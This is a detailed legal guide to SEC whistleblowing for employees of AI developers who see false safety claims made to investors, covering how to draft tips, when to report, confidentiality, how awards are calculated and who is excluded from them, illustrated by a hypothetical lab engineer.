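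Neither bill is known to have passed either chamber, and both will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Support from both parties has not been enough before. In 2019 the House voted 410 to 12 to protect internal reports under Dodd-Frank, but the Senate never took up the bill. Another attempt to amend Section 21F, set out in Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblower Protection Reform Act of 2021* (2021), also failed to become law.

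## Making the report

The SEC received about 26,000 whistleblower tips in the year to September 2026 and filed 348 enforcement actions, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). Its staff look at every tip but can investigate only a small share. The first person to read a tip about an AI lab may know little about AI and nothing about how that lab tests its models, so most of the work of writing a good report comes before filing.

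### What to put in a tip

The SEC requires a tip to name at least one person, company or website and to describe the alleged wrongdoing. A tip that meets only this minimum is unlikely to reach investigators. The SEC whistleblower office's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) says a tip is more likely to reach them if it identifies the people involved, gives specific examples or points to non-public records.

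The engineer at Larkfield should start with the false statement, copying it word for word from the slide and noting when the company showed it, who presented it and who saw it. If she has seen only a draft, she should say so, because the wording may have changed before the meeting.

The engineer should next give the facts that contradict the sentence. The SEC advises that direct knowledge or observation may help most, and she has plenty of it. She can also include what a colleague told her if she labels it second-hand. She should mention that the other three models passed their tests before anyone used them. She must declare under penalty of perjury that her information is true to the best of her knowledge, and an SEC lawyer who later found the omission would wonder what else she had left out.

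Safety staff are most likely to forget to include the link to a sale of securities, without which the tip is just a complaint about a product. An engineer may not know which funds bought shares, but she can still point the SEC to Larkfield's Form D, a press report that names the main investor, or the colleague in finance who put the slides together.

Form TCR, the SEC's form for tips, complaints and referrals, also includes a question about why the reporter thinks the conduct breaks the law, as Zuckerman Law's *SEC Whistleblower Tips* explains. She doesn't need to cite cases; it is enough to write that Larkfield told buyers of its shares something false and that its managers knew it was false.

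Here is a weak opening paragraph for her tip:

> Larkfield is recklessly rushing dangerous AI models into use. Its leaders claim to care about safety but ignore their own experts, and I believe people could die. Investors and the public deserve the truth.

And a strong one:

> On 10 June 2026, Larkfield's chief executive showed investment funds a slide that read, "No model enters internal use before passing our dangerous-capability tests." Larkfield sold those funds $2 billion of new shares later that month. The slide was false. Access logs I maintain show that staff began using one model on 3 February and another on 20 March, before either had passed. On 12 May the head of testing emailed this to the chief executive and the finance chief, and copied me.

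An SEC lawyer reading the first paragraph would not know which record to ask for, even if everything in it is true. It contains opinions where the lawyer needs facts, and it mentions investors but not what anyone told them. The second paragraph contains no claim that the models are dangerous. If the engineer thinks they are, she can say so further down, where it may help explain why investors would have cared.

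### Which documents to bring

Copying an employer's files wholesale can make an employee liable, as it did Mary Cafasso. When an employee takes less, courts and agencies tend to look closely at what she took and what she did with it.

In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance Co.* (2008), the federal appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states ruled against an employee who had joined a lawsuit over unequal pay. The insurer fired her after she gave her lawyers confidential customer files that had nothing to do with pay. The court weighed how she had obtained the documents, whom she gave them to, what they contained and why she handed them over. It also considered the company's privacy policy and whether she could have preserved the evidence without violating that policy. Although this was a discrimination case, its reasoning applies easily to whistleblowers.

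The Labor Department's appeals board was more sympathetic in *Vannoy v. Celanese Corp.* (2011), a case under Section 806. Matthew Vannoy had reported his employer to the tax authorities' whistleblower programme and taken company data that included the social security numbers of about 1,600 colleagues. The board sent the case back for a hearing on whether taking the data was a lawful part of his report, rather than treating it as an automatic bar to his claim.

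The May email and a few pages of the access logs would probably pass the *Niswander* test if the engineer gave them only to the SEC or her lawyer. Colleagues' personal details, source code and unrelated test results would not help her prove anything and would give Larkfield a reason to sue.

She could also lose an award by relying on privileged material. Under the SEC's definition of original information, in the eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, a whistleblower generally gets no credit for information from a communication protected by attorney-client privilege, with a narrow exception for disclosures that the rules on lawyers' conduct allow. If the May email had led to a thread in which Larkfield's lawyer gave advice, she should leave the thread out and ask her own lawyer what to do about it. Sending it could also harm the SEC's case, because Larkfield might argue that the investigators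 had read advice they had no right to see.

The SEC gives no credit for information if a US court finds that the whistleblower obtained it by committing a crime. California generally makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. An engineer there who secretly recorded the chief executive admitting that the slide was false could lose her award and face prosecution.

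### Telling the company first or the SEC first

The engineer has good reasons to tell the company first. She may have misunderstood the slide, and if she hasn't, Larkfield can correct it in an afternoon, while an SEC investigation may take years. An internal report also makes it harder for managers to claim they didn't know about the problem if they use the slide again.

The SEC does not require employees to report internally, but it encourages them to. Under its final rules, *Securities Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (Federal Register, 2011), taking part in a company's internal reporting system can increase a whistleblower's award.

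Under the 120-day rule, if a whistleblower reports internally and sends the SEC the same information within 120 days, the SEC treats it for award purposes as though it had arrived on the day of the internal report. Suppose she reports internally on day 0 and the head of testing goes to the SEC on day 60. She still counts as first if she files on day 100, but if she files on day 130, he counts as first and she can normally get credit only for what she materially adds to his account.

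If Larkfield investigates because of her report and gives the SEC the results, the SEC can also treat those results as having come from her. To qualify, she must have reported internally before or at the same time as she told the SEC, and filed with the SEC within the same 120 days.

The rule covers information that an employee provides through a company's "internal whistleblower, legal, or compliance procedures", so an email to a manager might not count if the company tells staff to use a hotline. The employee also has to prove when she reported, and the SEC may ask the company to confirm the date, so she should keep a dated copy of her report.

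A different 120-day period applies to employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit, and to officers and directors who learn of misconduct from someone else. They usually can't claim an award for what they learn that way until 120 days after they have told their supervisor or a senior legal or compliance officer. They can report sooner if they reasonably believe this is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. The engineer probably falls outside this group. A colleague who checks that Larkfield follows its safety framework might fall inside it, since that job closely resembles compliance work.

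An employee of a private lab has a reason to go to the SEC first, because under *Digital Realty* an internal report alone does not qualify them for Dodd-Frank's whistleblower protection. The SEC received a record number of tips in the fiscal year of that ruling, and Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) suggests that the ruling contributed.

An employee of a private lab can get most of the benefits of both an SEC report and an internal one by filing with the SEC first and reporting internally later the same day. If she reported internally first, a manager could dismiss her before she filed with the SEC. However, she may have to reveal the SEC report to benefit from its protection, which could end any chance of a quiet correction. At a listed company, an employee who expects her managers to respond honestly has less reason to contact the SEC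 first, because Section 806 protects the internal report.

### A timeline for the engineer

Suppose that Larkfield is private and takes longer to react than it did in the earlier example.

- **Day 0, 1 July 2026:** The engineer sends a memo about the slide through Larkfield's compliance hotline.
- **Day 50, 20 August:** Larkfield fires her because of the memo.
- **Day 100, 9 October:** She files Form TCR with the SEC.

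She keeps her place in line for an award because the 120-day period runs until 29 October. But she has no retaliation claim under federal securities law because she didn't report to the SEC until seven weeks after her dismissal. If she worked in California, state law can still help her. She also lost access to the logs on 20 August and now has to describe them from memory.

Now suppose she files with the SEC on 1 July and says so in the memo she sends an hour later. If Larkfield fires her on 20 August for reporting, she can sue under Section 21F for double back pay. The table also shows the same two sequences at a listed company.

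| Employer and sequence | Federal retaliation claim | Date the SEC uses for her information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private, memo on day 0, SEC on day 100 | None | 1 July |
| Private, SEC and memo on day 0 | Section 21F | 1 July |
| Listed, memo on day 0, SEC on day 100 | Section 806 | 1 July |
| Listed, SEC and memo on day 0 | Section 806 and Section 21F | 1 July |

To bring a claim under Section 806, she would have to file a complaint with the Labor Department by 16 February 2027, 180 days after the dismissal. Neither her report to the SEC nor the 120-day rule extends that deadline.

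Employees often delay because they want to be certain, although the law requires only a reasonable belief. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency reduced eight awards that year because the whistleblower had waited unreasonably long. While an employee waits, the company may also sell more shares to investors who rely on the same false statement.

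A whistleblower who delays may also lose her eligibility for an award. If the SEC, Congress, another federal authority or a state attorney general asks her about the subject before she has reported it, her answer does not count as voluntary. Questions from the company's own lawyers do not have this effect. Staff at OpenAI have some reason to consider this risk, because California is already suing the company over the Hugging Face attack.

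### Congress, journalists and the public

Section 806 covers reports to Congress as well as to managers, but an employee of a private lab who tells only a senator has no protection under either federal statute. California law may help if she gives information to a public body that is holding an inquiry. Under the 120-day rule, if she reports first to Congress, another federal authority, a state attorney general or her employer, and then to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC uses the date of her first report when it considers her for an award.

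Reporting to a journalist is much riskier. In *Tides v. Boeing Co.* (2011), Boeing had fired two of its auditors after they told a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's internal controls. The auditors argued that Section 806 should cover them because a newspaper story might lead Congress or a federal agency to act. The federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the statute protects only reports to the recipients it lists, which do not include the press. Dodd-Frank does not protect talking to the press either.

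The same applies to a post on social media. Federal labour law protects many employees who speak out together about their pay or working conditions, but it would not usually protect a warning that a model could harm the public.

Publishing first can also damage a later claim to an award. Telling a newspaper does not count as reporting to the SEC, and the 120-day rule does not cover disclosures to the press. If the SEC opens an investigation after reading the article, the engineer would have to show that the information came from her, and the SEC may ask others, including her employer, to confirm this. An employee determined to speak publicly should file with the SEC first, though the company could still sue her for publishing.

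### Filing, openly or through a lawyer

The engineer can use the SEC's online portal, or mail or fax a paper Form TCR. According to MoloLamken's *How can I file a whistleblower claim with the SEC*, the form covers her identity, the suspected violators, their conduct, and the evidence she has or knows about. It would be useful, for example, to state that the May email is in the chief executive's inbox.

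On the portal, she has to answer "yes" when asked whether she is filing under the whistleblower programme. The SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip* (2024) explains that this answer also brings extra confidentiality, so it is worth giving even if she doesn't want an award. The portal issues a submission number at once, while the SEC does not acknowledge paper forms. The number is worth saving because a retaliation claim may depend on proving that she filed before the company acted against her. Two colleagues who want to report together online must each file a tip and name the other in it.

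Someone who first contacts the SEC informally, perhaps by emailing a lawyer there, has 30 days to file properly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.21F–9 Procedures for submitting original information* (2024), missing this deadline makes her ineligible for an award based on that information, even if she sends it again later. The SEC must excuse the delay if the record clearly shows that she would otherwise qualify and she files within 30 days of learning about the requirement or hiring a lawyer, whichever comes first.

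**Anonymous filing.** Anyone may send the SEC an anonymous tip, but an anonymous reporter who wants an award needs a lawyer. She completes Form TCR, signs it under penalty of perjury and gives it to the lawyer. The lawyer checks her identity, reviews the form and submits the information under the lawyer's own name. The lawyer must also agree to hand over the signed form within seven days if the SEC suspects deliberate lies and asks for it. The reporter must reveal her identity to the SEC when she claims an award.

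**Confidentiality.** Even if she gives her name, the SEC may not disclose information that could reasonably be expected to identify her, except as Rule 21F-7 allows. The most important exception is that if the SEC sues Larkfield, it may have to give the defence documents that identify her. It may also share her information with prosecutors and other regulators, who must generally keep it confidential. Foreign authorities are not bound by the same statute, so the SEC decides what assurances to require from them. The SEC does not release whistleblowers' identities in response to freedom-of-information requests.

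In a small company, the investigation may reveal her identity. If the SEC demands the access logs for two particular models, Larkfield's managers will think of the few people who knew what those logs contained. She can note in the tip which details could identify her, and her lawyer can ask the SEC to request a wider set of records. The SEC does not have to agree, and a less specific request might miss the evidence.

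### After filing

Staff in the SEC's Office of Market Intelligence read the tip first. If they think it deserves further investigation, they send it to an enforcement team. If the SEC is already investigating the company, they pass it to the people handling that case. They may also refer a matter outside securities law, such as a tip that is entirely about a dangerous model, to another agency.

The engineer may never learn which of these happened. The SEC generally does not say whether it has opened an investigation or how one is going, even to the person whose tip prompted it. An investigator may call her within weeks, or she may hear nothing for years. If she hears nothing, she can't tell whether the SEC has rejected her tip or is working on it.

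The odds that a tip will lead to an SEC action are hard to estimate. Legal 500 reports that 235 of the SEC's 348 actions in fiscal 2026 were stand-alone cases rather than follow-ups to earlier ones, or fewer than one for every 100 whistleblower tips. This ratio understates the odds for a careful tip because many tips are worthless. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 that the SEC received in the previous year. However, less than 7% of the stand-alone cases, or at most 16, were against listed companies or their subsidiaries. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblower lawyers say AI is leading to a surge of tips, so competition for the staff's attention may also grow.

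The engineer can add information at any time by quoting her submission number, or by writing to the investigators if they have contacted her. If Larkfield shows the same slide to a new group of funds in December, she should tell the SEC quickly.

If a case succeeds and the sanctions are large enough for an award, the SEC posts a notice on its website, and the whistleblower has 90 days to file a claim. SEC staff who have worked with her may tell her about the notice, but they don't have to. She can sign up for email alerts, and she should keep reading them after she leaves the company, since the notice may appear years after her tip.

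## Estimating whether an award is possible

An employee can report a real fraud correctly and still receive no award. Section 21F requires the SEC to pay only if a whistleblower voluntarily gives it original information that leads to a successful SEC action with monetary sanctions of more than $1 million. The award is 10% to 30% of the money the authorities collect.

### The conditions

A report is not voluntary once the authorities have asked about its subject, and this rule can exclude people who go to the press first. Schepis (2025) points out that SEC staff may read the article and contact the source, who can then no longer volunteer the information. One such whistleblower argued in court that excluding him contradicted the plain meaning of "voluntarily". The D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected his challenge. He still seems to have won a partial victory,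 since Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed* describes the case as one in which the SEC failed to explain why it denied the award.

A person who already has a legal duty to give the SEC the information isn't giving it voluntarily either. If a court ordered Larkfield to accept an outside monitor who had to report violations to the SEC, the monitor could not claim an award for those reports.

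Original information comes from a person's own knowledge or analysis and is new to the SEC. The engineer's logs qualify. An OpenAI employee who only repeated what California alleges in its lawsuit would not, because the eCFR excludes information taken exclusively from court allegations or news reports, unless the person was a source for them. An outsider can qualify by analysing public material, for example by finding an unnoticed contradiction between a developer's published test results and its prospectus.

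The information must also have led to the action. Usually this means it caused the SEC to open an investigation or contributed significantly to an existing one. An internal report can count only if the employee also meets the 120-day deadline for telling the SEC. In a case before the D.C. Circuit (2026), a woman said her internal complaint had set off the events that ended in a successful SEC action, but she had given the SEC nothing before that action succeeded. According to Bloomberg Law's *Whistleblower Who Reported Internally Loses Bid for SEC Award* (2026), the court ruled that she was not entitled to an award.

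A settlement counts as a success even if the company admits nothing. The $1 million threshold applies to the money ordered, including penalties, disgorgement and interest. The SEC can combine two cases that arise from the same core facts, but a case about a false slide and a case about an unlawful exit agreement might not share enough facts.

The sanctions for a serious fraud can fall below the threshold. The only penalty in the SEC's settlement with Theranos and its founder was $500,000 against the founder, so that settlement alone could not have supported an award.

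Once sanctions in the SEC's own case exceed $1 million, a whistleblower can also claim a share of what certain other authorities collect because of her information. The Justice Department's criminal cases qualify, but civil suits by states or shareholders do not. A miner who told the SEC about Massey's false injury rate would have received no share of the $265 million that its investors recovered.

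### How the SEC sets the percentage

The eCFR's *§ 240.21F-5 Amount of award* gives the SEC discretion over the amount. A whistleblower can appeal a refusal to pay in court, but can't appeal the percentage if it is between 10% and 30%. That range applies to the combined award for everyone who qualifies in the case, so two whistleblowers share at most 30%.

The eCFR's *§ 240.21F-6 Criteria for determining amount of award* lists the only factors the SEC may consider. The table applies them to Larkfield.

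| Factor | Effect | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significance of the information | Raises | The engineer supplies the May email, which supports scienter |
| Assistance | Raises | She explains the access logs to investigators over several meetings |
| Law enforcement interest | Raises | Larkfield is still showing the slide to new investors |
| Use of internal reporting | Raises | She also used the compliance hotline |
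| Culpability | Lowers | She helped write the slide, or profited from the deception |
| Unreasonable delay | Lowers | She knew in June 2026 but waited until 2028 |
| Interference with internal reporting | Lowers | She gave the company's own investigators false logs |

When the SEC weighs law enforcement interest in setting an award, it may consider dangers to "investors or others". The materiality test mostly excludes harm to people who own no shares, but this factor lets the SEC pay more when a false safety claim put the public at risk. It can't raise the award above 30%, however, or make an award possible when the other conditions aren't met.

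Delay is the most common reason for a reduction. According to the SEC, delay lowered eight awards in fiscal 2025, while culpability lowered four and interference lowered none. Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in 2026* (2026), a law firm's review, describes an award of about $3.5 million to someone who waited at least 27 months to report, and who had a lawyer and knew about the programme for about a year of that time.

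The SEC normally pays the full 30% in smaller cases. This presumption applies if the maximum award is $5 million or less, the SEC does not reasonably expect later collections to push it above that limit, and the whistleblower has no negative factors against her. The SEC can still pay less if she gave only limited help or if paying the maximum would conflict with the programme's aims. According to older SEC guidance, about 75% of awards made up to then fell within the $5 million limit.

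### Three worked cases

In the first case, the engineer reports only the unlawful waiver in Larkfield's exit agreement, and the SEC fines the company $225,000, the same amount it fined Monolith. In the other two, she reports the slide, and the SEC collects $12 million in one case and $200 million, the amount of Boeing's penalty, in the other.

| | Agreement only | Slide, smaller case | Slide, larger case |
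| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordered and collected | $225,000 | $12 million | $200 million |
| Over $1 million? | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | No award | $1.2 million | $20 million |
| 30% | No award | $3.6 million | $60 million |
| Presumption of 30%? | No | Yes | No |

In the $12 million case, she would probably receive $3.6 million. If she had delayed unreasonably, the presumption would normally not apply, and a 20% award would give her $2.4 million. If the head of testing also qualified and the SEC gave him a third of the $3.6 million award, she would receive $2.4 million and he would receive $1.2 million.

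In the $200 million case, each percentage point is worth $2 million. The SEC may not lower the percentage because the award would be large, but it may raise the percentage if the award would be small. For a rough comparison with a real case, WFTV's *Whistleblower’s tip leads to $20M SEC award in Florida case* (2026) reports a June 2026 award of about $20 million where, according to the whistleblower's lawyers, sanctions exceeded $75 million. If the SEC collected all of the sanctions, the award was at most about 27% of them.

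Because of the $5 million limit, which corresponds to collections of about $16.7 million, a larger collection can lead to a smaller award. The engineer could expect $4.8 million from collections of $16 million, but she would receive $4 million from collections of $20 million if the SEC chose 20%.

These sums depend on the SEC winning a case. If she thought there was a 5% chance of the $12 million outcome and no chance of any other award, her expected award would be $180,000, less than half her $400,000 salary. The 5% is invented, and nobody has good data on the real chance for a tip like hers.

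### Money the SEC never collects

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), an award is a share of what the authorities "are able to collect". Suppose a court orders Larkfield to pay $200 million, but the company has already spent its money on chips and goes bankrupt. If the SEC recovers nothing, the engineer gets no award. If it later recovers $10 million from the bankruptcy, she could receive 10% to 30% of that, or $1 million to $3 million.

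A whistleblower can be granted an award and receive nothing, because the law ties each award to the money collected in the whistleblower's own case or related ones. In September 2025, the SEC granted an award to someone who had identified key witnesses and helped staff prepare subpoenas, but it paid nothing because it had not collected any money there. This was true even though the fund that pays all awards, which the SEC fills with sanctions from many cases, held about $319 million at the end of fiscal 2025.

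Collecting money from Anthropic is unlikely to be difficult after its public offering. Collecting from a start-up is riskier, especially if news of the fraud drives away its investors and customers.

### People who usually cannot claim

The SEC restricts awards for people whose jobs give them access to other people's reports of wrongdoing. Otherwise a compliance officer could earn millions by sending the SEC the complaints that staff brought to her.

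| Person | Can usually claim? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officer or director | Not for misconduct that someone else reported to them or that they learned of through compliance procedures | They are supposed to act on it |
| Lawyer | No | The information came from representing a client |
| Compliance or internal audit employee | No | Finding violations is their job |
| Outside firm doing compliance, internal audit or a legal investigation | No | The company hired it to find them |
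| Engineer who sees a violation in her own work | Yes | None of the exclusions applies |

An officer who discovers a fraud personally may still qualify for an award. If Larkfield's head of testing is a vice-president, he could claim one if he found the early use by reading the logs himself, but usually not if the engineer reported it to him as misconduct.

The exclusion for lawyers is especially strict, and they can claim an award only if their professional conduct rules permit the disclosure. Law360's *D.C. Circuit* (2024) reports that the court upheld the denial of an award to an in-house lawyer whose tip had led to an SEC case against his company, because he had not made the tip to serve his client's interests.

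The other groups can still use the three exceptions for financial harm, obstruction and the passing of 120 days. According to Outten & Golden, a chief compliance officer used the financial harm exception in June 2026 to obtain the full 30%, though the SEC had not yet collected anything. Danger to human life is not an exception, so an employee who fears that a model will kill people would also have to show a threat to the finances of the company or its investors.

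If an excluded employee gives the information to a friend who files the tip, the friend generally can't claim an award either, unless the information concerns a violation by that employee. These exclusions affect only the award, so a compliance officer who reports to the SEC can still be protected from retaliation.

### Are safety evaluators compliance staff?

No known ruling addresses whether a safety evaluator at an AI developer falls within these exclusions. The relevant exclusion covers an employee whose "principal duties involve compliance or internal audit responsibilities". Someone who measures whether a model can write malicious code is doing technical research, and the results are facts about the model. She probably falls outside the exclusion, even if managers use her results to decide whether to release the model.

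A colleague who checks whether each release followed the company's safety framework is in a weaker position. Before 2026 he could have argued that the framework was a voluntary policy and that by "compliance" the SEC means compliance with the law. California now requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so checking whether they do is partly legal compliance work. Many safety employees do both kinds of work, and the word "principal" suggests the SEC should look at what takes up most of their time rather than their job titles.

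Whether outside testers can claim an award depends largely on what the developer hired them to do. A firm that probes a new model for dangerous abilities is examining a product, which is neither an internal audit nor an investigation into possible violations of law. Its employees could probably claim an award if they saw the developer misreport their results to investors. A firm that certifies whether the developer followed its framework looks much more like a compliance auditor. A firm hired after an incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face, to investigate whether anyone broke the law would clearly fall within the exclusion.

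A developer could also have its lawyers hire the testers. If the testing then formed part of legal advice, the stricter rules on lawyers and privileged communications might apply, and the three exceptions would not help. Outside testers may therefore want to check who the client is and what the contract says the work is for.

### What the programme has paid

The number of tips in the table comes from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*, and the money ordered comes from National Law Review's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus*. The number of recipients for fiscal 2023 and 2024 comes from Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*.

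| Fiscal year | Whistleblower tips | Awards | Recipients | Money ordered in all SEC cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 18,000 | About $600 million | 68 | $4.9 billion |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 47 | $8.2 billion |
| 2025 | 27,000 | Over $60 million | 48 | $17.9 billion, or $2.7 billion as adjusted by the SEC |
| 2026 | 26,000 | Over $158 million | 65 | $1.1 billion |

Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the agency denied all 24 claims it decided in the first three months of fiscal 2026. It then awarded more than $50 million to one person in April and about $20 million to another in June. By 10 August the total was $88 million, nearly 90% of it for three people, according to Wang. Awards over the next seven weeks added about $70 million.

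The SEC published the full-year figures with its enforcement results in November. Its separate whistleblower report for fiscal 2026 is not known to have come out by early December. The previous year's report came out in February.

The recovery may not last, because awards usually come years after the tips and often well after the sanctions. A Reuters analysis in The Straits Times, *US SEC enforcement activity plunges two years into Trump administration* (2026), found fewer SEC actions in fiscal 2026 than in any year since 1991, and the lowest financial penalties since 2008. Even if the SEC collected all of the $1.1 billion and paid whistleblowers 30% of it, the awards would total only about $330 million.

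Dividing awards by tips gives a misleading success rate. For fiscal 2025, the rate is 48 out of 27,000, or about one in 560. Excluding the roughly 12,000 tips that came from two people, it is about one in 310. But most of the 48 recipients had probably reported years earlier, when there were fewer tips, and some had filed jointly. A good tip may also lead to a case with sanctions below $1 million, or the person who sent it may never apply for an award.

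In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, so about 15% of people whose claims were decided succeeded. That rate overstates the chances of someone about to submit a tip, because people can claim an award only after the SEC has won a large enough case. It may understate the chances of someone whose tip clearly started such a case, since many of those denied had little or no connection with the case they cited.

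Using the wrong count of tips can distort the calculation further. Orrick (2026) reports a record 53,753 for fiscal 2025, but that figure includes complaints and referrals of every kind, not only whistleblower tips.

### Do rewards improve reporting?

The best-known evidence that rewards encourage employees to report fraud comes from health care. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of those in health care, where the False Claims Act often pays people who report that a company has cheated the government. In other industries they exposed 14%. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, but the gap is large, and the researchers found no sign that the rewards produced more frivolous lawsuits.

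Rewards may also deter fraud. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards with companies already exposed under state law. They estimated that the Dodd-Frank programme made accounting fraud 12% to 22% less likely at the newly exposed companies. This estimate is more relevant to the SEC's programme than the health care figures, though it concerns accounting fraud rather than false safety claims.

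Other research suggests that offering a reward can discourage people from reporting. *The Incentives Matrix* (Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel, 2010) presented more than 2,000 employees with hypothetical misconduct. When people already felt a strong moral duty to report, money added little motivation, and a small reward could be less effective than none. In an experiment described in *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* (Leslie Berger, Stephen Perreault and James Wainberg, 2017), people were less willing to report a fraud too small to qualify for a reward than when no reward programme existed. An employee at an AI company who learns that a $225,000 agreement case would not qualify for an award might react the same way.

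These were hypothetical choices, and people may behave differently when their own jobs are at stake. Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo ran a laboratory experiment with real payments for *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020) and found that rewards substantially increased reporting without much weakening people's other motives. Overall, the evidence favours large rewards that people have a realistic chance of receiving, and is much less encouraging about small or unlikely ones. Wang reports that Stephen Kohn, whose firm represents whistleblowers and so has an interest in large awards, calls the SEC's recent practice of small awards and denials on technical grounds "self-defeating".

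Companies worry that employees will go to the SEC before giving managers a chance to fix the problem. The SEC (2010) recognised this risk when it proposed its rules, and the 120-day rule partly addresses it. Schepis objects that encouraging internal reports harms whistleblowers and makes it harder for the government to catch wrongdoing in progress. Both concerns are reasonable. At a private lab, the lack of federal protection for internal reports probably matters more than the award, because an employee can lose her job within days and may wait years to be paid.

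Safety employees may have unusually strong moral reasons to report, so the reward might matter less to them than to an accountant who finds false invoices. But many of them own shares in the company. Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, found that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while they were misreporting their finances, and that misreporting companies that granted more were less likely to face whistleblower allegations. If the Larkfield engineer owns $5 million of shares and her report would halve their value, she would lose $2.5 million by reporting. The $3.6 million award would exceed that loss, but she would receive it only if the SEC brings the case, wins it and collects the money.
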